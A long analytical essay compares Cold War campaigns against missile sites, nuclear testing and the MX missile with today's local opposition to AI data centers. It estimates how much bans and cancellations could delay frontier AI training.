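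Congress had many other reasons to question the system in 1969. The U.S. Army Center of Military History lists cost overruns on weapons, inflation, competing social needs, doubts about the threat, the prospect of arms talks and disagreement among scientists over whether the system would work. The war in Vietnam had also strained the budget. Time noted a new skepticism toward Pentagon proposals that had rarely faced close scrutiny before. In the summer of 1968, Johnson was ready to begin arms talks with the Soviet Union and might then have halted Sentinel, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia ended that plan.

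The suburban protests seem to have mattered most for timing. People had discussed antimissile systems for years without much passion, and Time magazine gave the selection of sites as one reason the dispute became heated when it did. Residents complained so loudly that their representatives had to take notice, just as skeptical legislators were running out of time to stop construction. Without the protests, many of the senators who opposed the system might have done so only later, after the Army had built part of it.

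On May 26, 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited antimissile systems in both countries. Von Hippel, writing with Kurokawa, says that public and congressional opposition forced Nixon to abandon his system. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, gave almost the opposite explanation. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, he called the system a "catalyst" for the arms agreements and said that the Soviet negotiators had worried most about defensive weapons. If he was right, the scientists could have prevented the treaty by winning the Senate vote in 1969, because the United States would have had less to trade. Both men were defending their own side, and their explanations are partly compatible. The Soviets feared the American system and Congress might have stopped funding it, so both governments had a reason to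 negotiate.

Moving the sites probably did silence many of the residents. Pelly had objected only to the location, and Yates had said that a change would make him more favorable. Before the move, Time magazine had predicted that it would reduce popular opposition. In Massachusetts the Army ended its main construction contract and froze another, which left Reading with nothing nearby to oppose. The scientists still had the Senate's attention, and they no longer needed protests at every proposed site to keep it.

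### Why the alliance worked

The scientists' objection to Sentinel applied wherever the Army put it, so they could use the anger in the suburbs and keep arguing after it faded, with the same experts and much the same evidence. If the Argonne scientists had relied only on the danger of an accident, Nixon's move to new sites would have undercut most of their case. An AI safety group that argued only about water and electricity in a siting fight would risk losing its case in the same way if the project moved.

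Congress also had to approve money for the whole Sentinel system every year, so a member who heard complaints about one site soon had a chance to vote against all of them. Philip Hart, who led the Senate opposition in 1969 with John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, came from Michigan, where the Army had planned a site near Detroit. AI companies build largely with private money, so local anger over data centers could have the same effect only if an alliance got a bill such as the one by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to a vote.

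The choice of sites also mattered for the arms race. An Army expert had conceded to Yates that Spartan missiles could protect Chicago from farther away. The Army wanted them close to cities partly so that it could add short-range Sprints later, which would have been a step toward the heavy system McNamara had warned about. Pucinski said that if the Army only ever intended to install Spartans, it should build the site 200 miles away. Residents who cared only about their own safety pushed the missiles out of the suburbs, which made it harder to expand the system in the way the scientists feared most. By contrast, a company that moves a data center to another county can still train the same model there.

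The scientists lost some of their influence inside the government by speaking publicly. Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, notably Garwin, gave Congress opinions that did not always match Nixon's policies. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, this angered Nixon, who abolished the committee shortly after his re-election. Testifying would have carried that risk even without the suburban protests. But the scientists' private advice had failed to stop Johnson in 1967, and Primack and von Hippel concluded in *Advice and Dissent* that scientists' public activity had influenced each of the technology disputes they studied much more than confidential advice had. AI safety groups with good contacts in companies and government have more to lose from a public campaign if those contacts are still getting results.

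## How a partial victory can end a campaign

When Nixon moved the antimissile sites out of the suburbs, many residents lost interest, but the scientists still had their argument and the support of half the Senate. Other campaigns have lost more when a government dealt with their supporters' most visible complaint. People join a campaign because of a harm they can see or feel. When the government removes that harm, many of them leave, and the campaigners who worried about something larger have less support. Such a concession is only a partial victory because the larger danger remains. A data center developer could offer one by recycling its cooling water and muffling its generators. The neighbors would be better off, but the company could still train the same AI models in the building.

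Accepting such an offer can be the right choice, since it may do real good and campaigners who refuse it may get nothing. Supporters also leave for unrelated reasons, so when a campaign fades after a concession, the concession may not be the cause. American campaigns against nuclear weapons faced all of these complications, starting with the campaign against nuclear tests.

### Fallout and the test ban

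In 1954, American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. By 1959, strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was showing up in wheat and milk, and scientists warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The historian Paul Boyer describes a nationwide fallout scare in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984).

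Contaminated milk could worry parents in any town, not just those near a missile base, and the scare helped make opposition to nuclear weapons a popular cause. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, started in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement about a danger unlike any before it. Another of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, looking anxiously at a little girl. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. Thousands attended a SANE rally in New York in May 1960 to call for an end to the arms race itself, and in 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities.

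The treaty the Senate ratified on September 24, 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Before the vote, President Kennedy agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development, according to Papers Past's *Senate Begins Debate*. A record of the debate in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* shows that the administration had promised senators an intensive program of underground tests and strong weapons laboratories. Continuing the arms race through underground testing was therefore part of the bargain that secured ratification.

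Boyer reports that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and that some of the weapons were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison exaggerates the increase because the earlier period included the temporary halt in testing, but testing clearly continued on a large scale. American engineers also developed missiles that could carry up to 16 warheads, each with its own target.

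Public concern fell anyway. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon dropped off the list of urgent problems. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. Hundreds of delegates had attended the Student Peace Union's earlier conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organization disbanded.

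The two polls were six years apart, so they cannot show that the treaty caused the drop, and Boyer gives several other explanations. The superpowers got on better after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so people had some reason to think war was less likely. Nuclear power plants made atomic energy seem more benign. Strategists argued, in language few outsiders could follow, that the weapons existed only to deter an attack. Then the Vietnam War came to dominate the news and the protest movement. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63% named Vietnam and 2% named nuclear war.

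Another of Boyer's explanations is that once the treaty moved testing underground, nothing in daily life reminded people of the bomb. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that people hardly thought about the missiles because they couldn't see, feel, taste or smell them.

The order of events suggests that the treaty and the easing of tensions started the decline and Vietnam prolonged it. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noticed the change of mood in January 1964, over a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam. He attributed it to the treaty, the calm over Cuba and signs of better relations with Moscow. SANE lasted longer, and a dispute over allies probably hurt it more than the treaty did. Its board decided to put Vietnam first, its leaders disagreed about how closely to work with the radical wing of the antiwar movement, and several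 resigned in 1967. Membership and influence then fell steeply, according to EBSCO.

Some younger activists took the treaty as a reason to work on other things. In 1963 Students for a Democratic Society, the leading radical group on campuses, cited it as evidence that the people running the government wanted to avoid nuclear war and could be relied on to do so. The group sent organizers into poor neighborhoods to help residents with their own grievances, and the organizers found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. AI safety volunteers at a zoning hearing could easily find that residents care much more about local problems than about catastrophic AI risk.

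The treaty still did good, because it ended American and Soviet tests in the open air. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld called it an "ecological blessing" as well as "an arms-control disaster". Kennedy, in a message that appeared in Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*, described it as the first concrete result of 18 years of American efforts to limit the arms race. That July, Papers Past's *Senate Fight Expected* reported that he hoped to go on to a complete ban if the two governments could agree on inspections. If campaigners had held out for the complete ban, they might have ended up with no treaty and more strontium-90 in the milk. Afterward, they had difficulty interesting frightened parents in tests that no longer reached their children.

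### The MX missile

The MX missile carried ten warheads, each accurate enough to destroy a Soviet missile in its underground silo. The Air Force feared that Soviet warheads could soon do the same to its own Minuteman missiles, so it wanted to hide the new ones. In 1979, President Carter chose a plan to move each of 200 missiles among 23 shelters on its own loop of road in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. The Soviets would have to attack all 4,600 shelters to be sure of hitting every missile. Officials put the cost at $33 billion, apparently a compromise between a Pentagon estimate of $23 billion and a budget office estimate of $40 billion (Zwart 1986, *Modernizing Strategic Nuclear Forces*).

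The Air Force intended to close only 33 square miles to the public, but the shelters would spread over about 15,000 square miles and need more than 10,000 miles of roads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts* (2019). Building them would also use up scarce groundwater. Residents also realized that the missiles would make their valleys one of the first places the Soviets would attack.

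The opposition united people who were often at odds. Environmentalists and pacifists worked with ranchers from the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement against federal control of western land, according to an American Historical Association essay (2022). Western Shoshone activists sued the government in October 1979, arguing that the project violated their 1863 treaty. Arms-control experts warned that the Soviets would have a reason to fire first in a crisis if they thought the MX missile could destroy their missiles on the ground. Memories of fallout also strengthened the opposition. Kayleen Bundy, a mother of four from southern Utah, said residents doubted the Air Force because officials had misled them about the Nevada tests of the 1950s and 1960s.

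Members of the coalition disagreed about the missile itself. Bundy joined other opponents on a speaking tour in the fall of 1981, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Diverse group closes ranks to oppose MX deployment* reported that some of the speakers rejected the MX altogether while others doubted only the plan to base it on land. Edwin Firmage, a law professor at the University of Utah, supported the missile but criticized the basing in his first article. He told WGBH that he soon came to oppose the MX anywhere, because such an accurate weapon made sense only for a first strike.

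Firmage, a descendant of the Mormon leader Brigham Young, spent years quietly lobbying the heads of the church, his son recalls in Barnes's interview *My Dad Moved the Mormon Church on Nukes*. On May 5, 1981, they came out against the plan. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981) begins by condemning the arms race in general, but most of it concerns the danger of concentrating missiles in one region, the shortage of water and the arrival of tens of thousands of workers. The leaders said they would object to such a concentration in any part of the country. They asked the government to find a safer and quicker way of protecting the nation, but did not ask it to cancel the missile.

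The New York Times called the statement "an oddly selective summons to national morality", according to Today in Mormon History's *40 years ago today* (2021). But about 70% of Utah's people were Mormons, and Governor Scott Matheson told Time that the president would find the church hard to ignore (*Mormon leaders protest*).

On October 2, President Reagan dropped the shelters but ordered the completion of the MX, with a limited number to go into existing silos. A reporter asked whether the Mormon Church or Reagan's friend Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada had influenced the decision. Reagan said no and argued that the Soviets could build missiles as quickly and cheaply as the United States could build shelters (Reagan Library, 1981). He had also criticized Carter's plan during the 1980 campaign. Still, he made the announcement two weeks after a reportedly bitter meeting with Laxalt and Senator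 Jake Garn of Utah, and presidents have little reason to admit giving in to pressure.

People who had objected only to the shelters no longer had a reason to campaign. Some opponents were already trying to take the argument beyond the Great Basin, with a speaking tour that was in Montana that week, but the Air Force still got its missile. The first ten MX missiles went on alert near Cheyenne, Wyoming, in December 1986, and the MX stayed in service until 2005.

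The coalition left useful contacts in the region, mainly for later disputes over military land. One activist told High Country News that miners and ranchers were still the first people she called when the military wanted more land. She and others regarded the alliance as a model, but holding it together had required some members to stay silent about bigotry. Cecil Garland, a rancher who became a folk hero for his speech against the MX, held virulently racist and antisemitic views, and some of his allies had heard such talk and said nothing.

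The argument that the coalition achieved more than a change of site begins with the numbers. Carter's plan would have added 2,000 warheads to the 2,100 already on Minuteman missiles. The Air Force ended up with 50 MX missiles, a quarter of the original number, and each took the place of a Minuteman with three warheads. The net gain was

50 × (10 − 3) = 350 warheads.

Congress made the final cut to the MX program, for reasons that had little to do with Utah's water. After the shelter plan failed, Reagan proposed placing 100 silos close together, hoping that the first Soviet explosions would disable the warheads that followed. Congress refused to fund the idea. A presidential commission then recommended putting 100 missiles in old Minuteman silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been a main reason for building the MX. In May 1985 the Senate voted 78 to 20 to stop at 50 missiles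 unless the administration found a better way to base them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?*, critics objected to the exposed silos, and voters were pressing members of Congress about the budget deficit.

The coalition had nevertheless helped to create this problem for the Pentagon. James Woolsey, a member of the commission, said in 1985 that Carter's shelters were probably still the cheapest alternative and the most likely to survive an attack. If the Air Force had been building them by then, critics would have lacked one of their best arguments for limiting the program. The deficit might have shrunk it anyway, but the coalition, including the members who cared only about the desert, probably deserves part of the credit.

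This indirect effect depended on how closely the weapon was tied to its site. The MX needed an enormous area of thinly populated land to do what the Air Force wanted, and it became much harder to justify without one. AI models are not tied to a particular place in this way.

### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying all nuclear weapons. Their demand, which became known as the nuclear freeze, covered both the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed and the MX missile, wherever the Air Force based it.

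The campaigners organized town by town without needing a local grievance. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a nuclear freeze supported it, and so did 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings in March 1982. That June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, then the largest political rally in American history. In the fall, ten states and other places, together holding about a third of the country's electorate, voted on freeze proposals, and nine of the ten states approved them. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* also cites five polls from 1983 in which support averaged 72%.

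Many freeze supporters joined because they feared nuclear war itself. Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* described its effects in detail, and in April 1982 people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils about them. AI safety groups can take some encouragement from this, since fear of a catastrophe that nobody had experienced drew far more people than any siting fight. But members of Reagan's administration had given the campaign unusual help by talking openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defense official who spent the 1980s campaigning against the arms race, told ZNetwork that the movement might not have existed under another president.

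Reagan's staff looked for ways to weaken the campaign without agreeing to a freeze. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes White House memos about how to do this. One aide thought the administration would have to use the word "freeze" to win over any significant part of the movement. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield that critics called Star Wars. He said it could make nuclear weapons obsolete. This was a bigger promise than a freeze, and people could believe it without joining a protest.

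Congress also gave the freeze campaign less than it seemed to. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to begin. A week later Congress authorized money for the MX missile, and in November the Senate rejected the resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won in a landslide, so many people who favored a freeze must have voted for him. Ellsberg concluded that the arms race was a low priority for most of them, as data centers are for most voters now.

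A broad demand therefore did not protect the campaign from partial victories. Forsberg thought the campaign's first mistake was believing that a nonbinding resolution meant anything. She had wanted Congress to withhold money for new nuclear weapons unless the president proposed a freeze and the Soviets refused it. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez resembles her idea because it would pause data center construction until Congress regulates AI. However, legislators could still offer a moratorium instead of rules on AI models.

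Wittner argues that the freeze campaign succeeded despite its losses. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He later negotiated with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who said he had absorbed ideas from antiwar organizations. By the early 1990s both countries had reduced their arsenals. Public support for higher military spending also fell, from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007).

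Wittner goes too far in saying that the campaign secured its objectives. Reagan seems to have sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev had economic reasons to cut military spending, so the two men might have reached some agreement without the protests. But the protests made it politically damaging for Reagan to keep refusing to negotiate, and they probably made the talks start sooner.

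By then the campaign was fading. News coverage had fallen off after 1983, and in 1987 the organization merged with SANE, which had revived along with it. The merged group still exists as Peace Action. Most of the million people who marched in New York did not stay involved. David Cortright, who once led the merged group, told ZNetwork that success makes people forget a movement and return to their normal lives. His interviewer, Catherine Cevoli, had volunteered for the freeze in the early 1980s because she thought the world might end in her lifetime. By the late 1990s about 35,000 nuclear weapons remained, and she wrote that she no longer thought about the arms race.

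## Whether blocking data centers slows dangerous AI development

Unlike the MX missile, AI models do not depend on a particular site, so residents who block a data center may only change where a company trains its models. If blocking data centers did slow the training of the most capable models, AI safety groups would benefit from local opposition even in towns where nobody worried about extinction.

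### How many projects opponents have stopped

Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that developers canceled 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023. The figures come from Heatmap Pro, a research service run by the news site Heatmap. The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt can supply a mid-sized city. Only 99 of the 770 planned projects Heatmap Pro found were contested.

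Cancellations then became more frequent. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports that at least 20 projects were canceled in the first three months of the year. Together they would have used 3.5 GW and cost more than $41.7 billion. The largest was a 1 GW project near Port St. Lucie, Florida. Its developers had promised to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings far enough back that drivers could not see them. The developers still lost a planning board vote, and they withdrew in February after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed state regulation of AI.

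Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, publishes larger numbers because it counts delays as well as cancellations. Its *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but these made up more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

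Most of these projects are probably delayed rather than canceled. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones over two years, so blocked projects made up only 28% of the total. Heatmap Pro's 20 cancellations in early 2026 are a similar share of Data Center Watch's 75 projects, although the two organizations use different methods.

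In the most recent count, another tracker, Relae, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

### Which of those projects companies would have built

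Announcing a data center costs little, so some canceled proposals would not have been built anyway. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the industry for investors, say developers can need more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. Their article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) treats a project as likely only once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. By their count, American utilities have received requests to connect more than 1,000 GW of large projects, most of them highly speculative. They find that most cancellations happen early, before anyone has ordered equipment.

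The SemiAnalysis article responded to an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate, which Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had reported in February. Sightline thought that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late because of power shortages, scarce equipment and local opposition. SemiAnalysis replied that its own forecast for the end of 2026 had hardly changed in six months, moving by about 1% for buildings that the largest cloud companies construct themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

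That is good evidence that opposition was not slowing AI much in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years. If a data center takes four years to complete, a project that a county rejected in early 2026 would not have opened until about 2030, so its loss could not have changed a forecast for 2026. SemiAnalysis also published in June, before New York and several other governments acted.

Opponents have had less success against well-funded projects. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline Township, Michigan, began weeks after the community rejected it. The developer had sued, and the township, which could not easily afford a long case, settled. The campus is for OpenAI and Oracle, so it is the kind of project that AI safety groups would most like to stop.

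Developers who give up a site often look for another. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that withdraw a plan before the vote, so that other counties cannot point to a public defeat, and then move to a friendlier place or submit a new design. Large companies hold land in several places for this reason. Professor Aldrich expects the same in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*: "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate."

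The developer of a data center planned for Matthews, North Carolina, withdrew before the town council could vote in October 2025. The project could plausibly have moved elsewhere, but researchers can't tell from a withdrawal alone. They would have to follow the customer rather than the developer, and customers often keep their names out of local applications. The share of blocked capacity that is built elsewhere is therefore unknown, although it is the most important number in estimates of delay.

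### New York's moratorium and the others

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause the building of very large data centers. Her executive order covers new projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It gives officials up to a year to decide how to measure the effects of these projects on the power grid, water, air and the state's climate goals. The state also plans to reconsider tax breaks for developers and make them contribute to grid upgrades. Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* likewise describes the pause as time to decide how to assess environmental effects, and none of these purposes concerns which AI models companies train.

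Some legislators want stricter rules. A state bill that would impose them was on its way to Hochul in early December, with support from environmental advocates and many upstate residents, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Other states have been slower. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it in April. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to copy New York, even though most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has since asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD calls a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). In October a Virginia senator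 proposed a three-year halt. If it passed, that bill would matter far more than New York's order because Virginia has more data centers than any other state.

Local pauses vary widely in length. The Rockefeller Institute describes the pause in Lysander, New York, where more than 350 residents attended the meeting. The other four pauses in this table come from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

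| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysander, New York | May 7 | Six months | A proposed 300-megawatt data center |
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One year | Google's $2 billion plan in a neighboring Minnesota city |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18 months | Time to write rules before any project arrived |
| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six months | Approaches to neighboring communities |
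| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Through 2031 | Limited water, with no specific proposal |

Only Lysander was responding to a proposal to build there. Knuhtsen and colleagues similarly found that moratoria mostly cover places where companies had planned little or nothing. Maine, for example, had less than 5 megawatts of data center capacity planned. A ban in such a place stops no current project, but it removes an alternative location for developers, so it could become important if enough other places adopted one.

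### Training sites and inference sites

AI safety groups worry mainly about the training of the most capable models, which needs a different kind of site from most other computing. Training one of these models takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and because the chips constantly exchange results, companies put them close together on campuses with very large supplies of power. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, is easier to spread out because a small group of chips can answer a question without waiting for the rest. A company can therefore divide inference among many ordinary data centers, including some near its customers.

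Only a few companies train frontier models, and they do their largest training runs at a small number of campuses. Known examples include xAI's Colossus in Memphis and the Abilene, Texas, campus of Stargate, OpenAI's construction program. Most of the data centers that towns fight over are not among these campuses. A campaign that stopped 20 data centers that only run trained models could make chatbots slower or more expensive without delaying the next training run.

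The distinction between training and inference sites is useful but not fixed. Companies can use a training campus for inference once a model is finished. They also increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Much of that work resembles inference and can run in several places. Google and others have trained models across more than one campus. Advocates therefore have a harder time telling a planning commission what a proposed data center will do, and companies can more easily manage without any single site.

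Local opposition does not appear to have permanently stopped any campus that a leading company was already building for its most capable models, but it has helped delay at least one very large project, Project Jupiter, a planned Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June that the campus would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects it to have no power before 2029.

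The delay came from permitting the power supply. The developers planned two separate gas-fired power systems, each with emissions just under the threshold for a stricter review, and state regulators found both emissions limits too close to that threshold to enforce. The regulators then postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, but these also needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, environmental groups intervened in the federal case, and the federal energy regulator opened a full review.

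Knuhtsen and colleagues think organized opposition slowed every step, but they consider the missing pipeline the main obstacle. They add that such opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size. Judging from Project Jupiter, opponents seem able to hinder a training campus more by contesting its gas supply and air permits than by turning out in large numbers at a zoning hearing. OpenAI can use other campuses in the meantime, so a two-year delay in New Mexico does not necessarily delay its models by as much.

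### How much time a ban could buy

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on data center construction in a single state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours. A simple calculation gives a similar figure.

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor G each year, and a ban removes a fraction f of it. Companies are left with (1 − f) of the capacity they would have had. They catch up with the level they would have reached after d years, where (1 − f) × Gᵈ = 1. Solving for the delay gives

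d = −ln(1 − f) / ln(G).

New York's share is probably around 1%. Projects seeking to connect to its grid add up to more than 12 GW, compared with the more than 1,000 GW that SemiAnalysis counts nationally. Both figures include plans that nobody will build, and some of the projects are not data centers, so this is only a rough guide. If capacity triples each year and the ban removes 1%, the delay is

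−ln(0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 0.0091 years ≈ 80 hours.

If companies build nine-tenths of the missing capacity elsewhere, the loss falls to 0.1% and the delay to about 8 hours, in the middle of Narayanan's range of 5 to 10 hours. That range corresponds to a net loss of 0.06% to 0.13% of capacity. An estimate that low makes sense for a state with few data centers or one whose projects mostly relocate, but it would be too low for a state with a large share of construction that companies could not easily move elsewhere.

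The research group Epoch AI has measured the world's AI computing capacity doubling about every seven months since 2022. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, slightly faster than threefold, and it cuts the delay from 80 hours to 74. Electricity use grows much more slowly. S&P Global puts the power demand of American data centers at 82.3 GW in 2026, up 28% in a year, and using that rate would lengthen the delay to 15 days. But the growth of computing capacity is the better measure, because newer chips do more computing with each watt and many data centers do not run AI.

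The next table shows the delay in days, using the factor of 3.3. Each column assumes that companies build a different share of the blocked capacity elsewhere.

| Capacity the ban blocks | None relocates | Half relocates | Nine-tenths relocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| 25% | 88 | 41 | 8 |
| 50% | 212 | 88 | 16 |

The cancellations so far roughly match the second row. Heatmap Pro's totals for 2025 and early 2026 add up to 8.2 GW, a tenth of current American data center demand (82.3 GW). If all those projects would otherwise have been built and run AI, and none were replaced, opponents would have delayed AI by about a month. The actual delay is probably a few days or less, because many of the projects were speculative and some will have moved elsewhere. It could be longer if AI accounts for only a small part of the 82.3 GW, since the blocked projects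 would then equal a larger share of AI capacity.

The formula leaves out several things, most of which shorten the real delay. Progress also comes from better training methods, which need fewer new buildings. A company that loses 1% of its capacity can cut only inference and leave its training runs alone. A temporary ban lets developers prepare plans and buy equipment while they wait, then build faster when it ends. But if a ban hit a company that had no spare capacity for a large training run, the company might wait months for one particular campus.

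The formula also doesn't show when the delay would begin. A construction ban mostly affects buildings that would have opened years later. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer, thinks extinction could come within two years, and a ban would cause almost no delay in that time.

### What could make the delay longer

Supporters of blocking data centers can reply that nobody intends to stop at one state. Each new ban blocks a larger share of construction, which lengthens the delay. It also leaves companies fewer places to relocate to, which moves the result toward the left-hand column of the table. If bans covered half of all capacity and companies could replace only half of what they lost, the delay would be about three months.

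Any group of bans that large would have to include Texas. In April, the state's main grid operator was assessing requests from large projects for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott has since paused new grid connections and ordered an audit, according to Data Center Watch's September briefing. But SemiAnalysis estimates that 311 GW of the Texas requests come from data centers that will never be built, and says an earlier state law slowed speculative requests by requiring fees and proof of land control. The audit could similarly remove weak proposals and help serious ones connect sooner.

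If electricity is what AI companies lack, blocking one data center may simply leave more of it for another on the same grid. Energy developers canceled 1,891 American power projects in 2025, with a combined capacity equal to about a quarter of what the country already has, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). Transformers are also scarce, with waiting lists of three or four years, so when one buyer drops out, the next takes its place. Blocking a data center slows AI only to the extent that suitable sites are scarcer than chips, power and equipment.

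A data center site that already has a grid connection can be hard to replace, because a new connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Blocking such a site costs the company much more than blocking a field with no power line. Companies have responded by building their own gas plants next to their data centers, which avoids the wait but gives opponents another permit to contest, as in New Mexico.

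Opposition also raises costs, though probably not enough to deter frontier developers. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, which it leases to the city for $10 a year. The plant cost about 0.2% of the price of the Saline campus. A company that expects enormous profits from a better model will readily pay such sums. Smaller developers have less money and less experience with local politics, so high costs could push them out and leave more of the industry to the richest companies. That would be a setback for campaigners who fear extreme concentration of power.

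Fear among investors could have a larger effect than the bans themselves, because developers borrow heavily and lenders dislike unpredictable delays. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that after New York's order, the industry's supporters worried that Democrats in other states would feel encouraged to add restrictions. Knuhtsen and colleagues say such worries had already affected equipment makers' share prices, but their orders remained strong. Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis both sell research on the risks to these projects, so neither is a disinterested source on how worried investors should be. Lenders charging more to finance data centers in contested counties than similar ones elsewhere would be a clear sign of the effect.

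A national ban would be much more powerful than any set of local ones, since a developer could no longer move to the next state. One can estimate its effect from the change in growth. If a one-year halt in the United States reduced the world's growth in AI capacity from threefold to twofold that year, the delay would be

1 − ln(2) / ln(3) ≈ 0.37 years,

or a little over four months. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is the main proposal of this kind. Its effect on training would still depend on what companies did with the data centers they have. They could replace old chips with better ones in the same buildings, and give training a larger share of them.

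The ban would also need export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to other countries. Otherwise, chip makers could sell abroad the chips that Americans had no room to install, much as other oil would have replaced part of what Keystone XL was meant to carry. Export controls would leave many of those chips with nowhere to be installed, but companies could still use chips already outside the country, and China could keep making its own.

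### Building abroad or in scattered sites

Moving data centers abroad is difficult. Fortune (2026) reported that at a conference in Macau in September, an industry speaker said demand in Asia also far exceeded supply, and an architect who designs data centers described pushback in many parts of the world. Asian cities short of land already have data centers 10 or 11 stories high near people's homes. Data Center Watch has also found campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. There is little evidence so far that American opposition has driven the training of leading models overseas. A large move seems unlikely without a national ban, because companies have so many American sites to try first.

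If training did move, AI safety groups could lose time, and the international treaty they want to pause the most advanced training could become harder to verify. Governments would have to check that nobody was cheating, and large campuses are easy to watch. SemiAnalysis followed the progress of one in New Jersey by looking for rooftop chillers in satellite pictures. An inspector could also ask an electricity company who was using a gigawatt.

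A company that split the same work among dozens of smaller buildings would be harder to detect. It could use existing warehouses, as xAI did for its first Memphis site, and avoid much of the zoning process. Sending data between distant buildings makes some kinds of training slower and more expensive, which has so far favored large campuses. Local opposition makes large campuses less attractive because they become the riskiest projects to propose. New York's order has a similar effect because it exempts any project that needs 50 megawatts or less.

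## Whether concern about local harm leads to concern about catastrophe

Since blocked data centers have probably delayed AI by no more than a few days, an alliance would help AI safety groups mainly by bringing them supporters. A resident who fights a data center over water might come to worry about the AI models it runs and keep campaigning after the dispute ends. Some AI safety campaigners expect this because talk of extinction has mobilized few people. Researchers have tested which harms make people want to act and how one worry about AI affects another, but they know very little about who stays involved.

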